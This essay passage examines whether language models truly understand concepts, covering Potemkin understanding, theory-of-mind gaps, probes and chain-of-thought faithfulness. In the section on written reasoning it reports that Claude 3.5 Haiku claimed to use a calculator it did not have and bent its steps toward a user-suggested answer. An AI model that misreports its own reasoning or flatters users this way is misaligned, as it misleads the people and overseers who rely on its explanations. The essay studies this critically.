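*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. In the paper's notation, f is a person's interpretation of a concept, which marks each example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that only a person with f = f*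 would get entirely right. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it gets the whole keystone right but its own f differs from f*.

The main test used the definition of a concept as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, produce an example, and edit one.

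| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The first two columns of figures differ for classifying because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled those error rates so that 1 would mean guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The objection is reasonable, but the post then halves the rates for all three tasks, and the researchers say they doubled only the one for classifying.

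The post's better objection is that the researchers tested no people. They claim that no human would combine right and wrong answers in this way, but students do memorize definitions that they can't apply. In Berry and Broadbent's study, players who received instruction got better at answering questions about the sugar factory but not at controlling it. The gap is probably smaller in people, as the post's author also thinks, but we can't tell how much smaller without a human score.

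Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too easy a keystone. They also tried requiring several correct classifications first, which helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and even a model that is right 95% of the time would do that only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

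They also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. They had each model produce an example or a non-example, then asked it in a new conversation which one it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o's result doesn't fit a single wrong rule like the 5-8-5 haiku. In a related test, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not agree with its own answer when grading it.

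All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and apparently no one has published a retest on the frontier models of late 2026. Similar gaps still turn up in smaller models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognized what people in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but used that information correctly only 27.5% of the time. For example, such a model might answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On another set of stories, though, a Qwen model was better at using such information than at recognizing it.

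A model can also contain knowledge that doesn't reach its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a probe that used the internal activations of a small Qwen model to tell dangerous medical cases from harmless ones. Given one random case of each kind, the probe would score the dangerous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a 53-point gap, although the two figures measure different things. Still, the model clearly missed many cases that a probe could pick out.

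*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for such failures. The ability may be missing, the model may have it but not use it unprompted, or the information may not be connected to the part of the model that chooses actions. Prompting models to think about other people's beliefs before they act often helps, which supports the second explanation for at least some tasks.

### Reasoning in writing

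Most leading language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This appears to be reasoning from an explicit model. No part of the toy balance-scale network could take the connection weight for distance as an input, whereas a language model reads back the steps it has written and can check them, correct them and build on them.

But a model's answer may not depend on the steps it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues found cases where the written steps matched the model's computation and cases where they didn't, all in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had found the square root of 64, and it had. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have and apparently guessed. When the user suggested an answer to a similar problem, the model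 adjusted its steps to arrive at that answer.

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 by writing 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds them to get 1,692. A researcher can change the 282 to 292 and let the model continue. If it now answers 1,702, it was using the written step. If it still answers 1,692, it may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake, as someone who understood multiplication would. To tell which, the researcher has to look at what the model writes after the change as well as its final answer.

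Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) collects results from experiments like this. In one, 30% to 60% of the steps that open models wrote for maths problems barely affected the answer. In another, a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when researchers replaced its correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones. In a third, strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares the written steps to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

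This is a plausible account of some models on some tasks. It's harder to believe of a long mathematical proof, where later steps use definitions and results from earlier ones. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck thinks the company's models reason as a human would, and cites the proof one of them produced in May 2026 for the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. But OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of that model's reasoning. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw text private, so outsiders can't change a step and see what happens. The experiments Quanta Magazine describes mostly used smaller, open models, and the researchers it interviewed accept that the results may not apply to the newest ones.

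Even when a model relies on its written steps, it can misuse them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that AI agents carried out the decisions they had stated, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. Models may also need to write out less of their reasoning as they improve. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text.

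### Which parts of the human distinction carry over?

The distinction between a model that only drives behaviour and one that its owner can also state applies quite well to language models. Claude can't state the method it uses to add, just as a fielder can't state how he catches a ball. The language model that learned Gregor Samsa's preferences could at first only act on them, and later could state them. It is better to ask whether a system can state its model for a particular task than whether it can do so in general, since Claude correctly explained how it answered a medical question but wrongly explained how it added.

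A good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person. A nine-year-old who can explain why a block tips can usually balance it too, because she has had to work with blocks herself to reach that explanation. A language model is trained on millions of explanations and can learn to produce them without first acquiring the skill they describe. Explaining something in one's own words, one of the abilities on Hills's list, is demanding for a person but may be one of the easiest for a language model. Drawing the right conclusion in a new case is a better test of whether the model understands.

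Children and chatbots also correct mistakes differently. A child who gives up the rule that everything balances at its middle will treat the next block differently. A chatbot can acknowledge that its line doesn't rhyme and write a better one, but its weights stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless the developers train it further or give it a record of what went wrong.

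Writing out the steps can partly make up for this. If Claude writes 6 + 9 = 15 and carries the 1 before it gives a sum, the schoolbook method may really produce the answer. Its description of how it adds would then be true, but only for sums it works out in writing.
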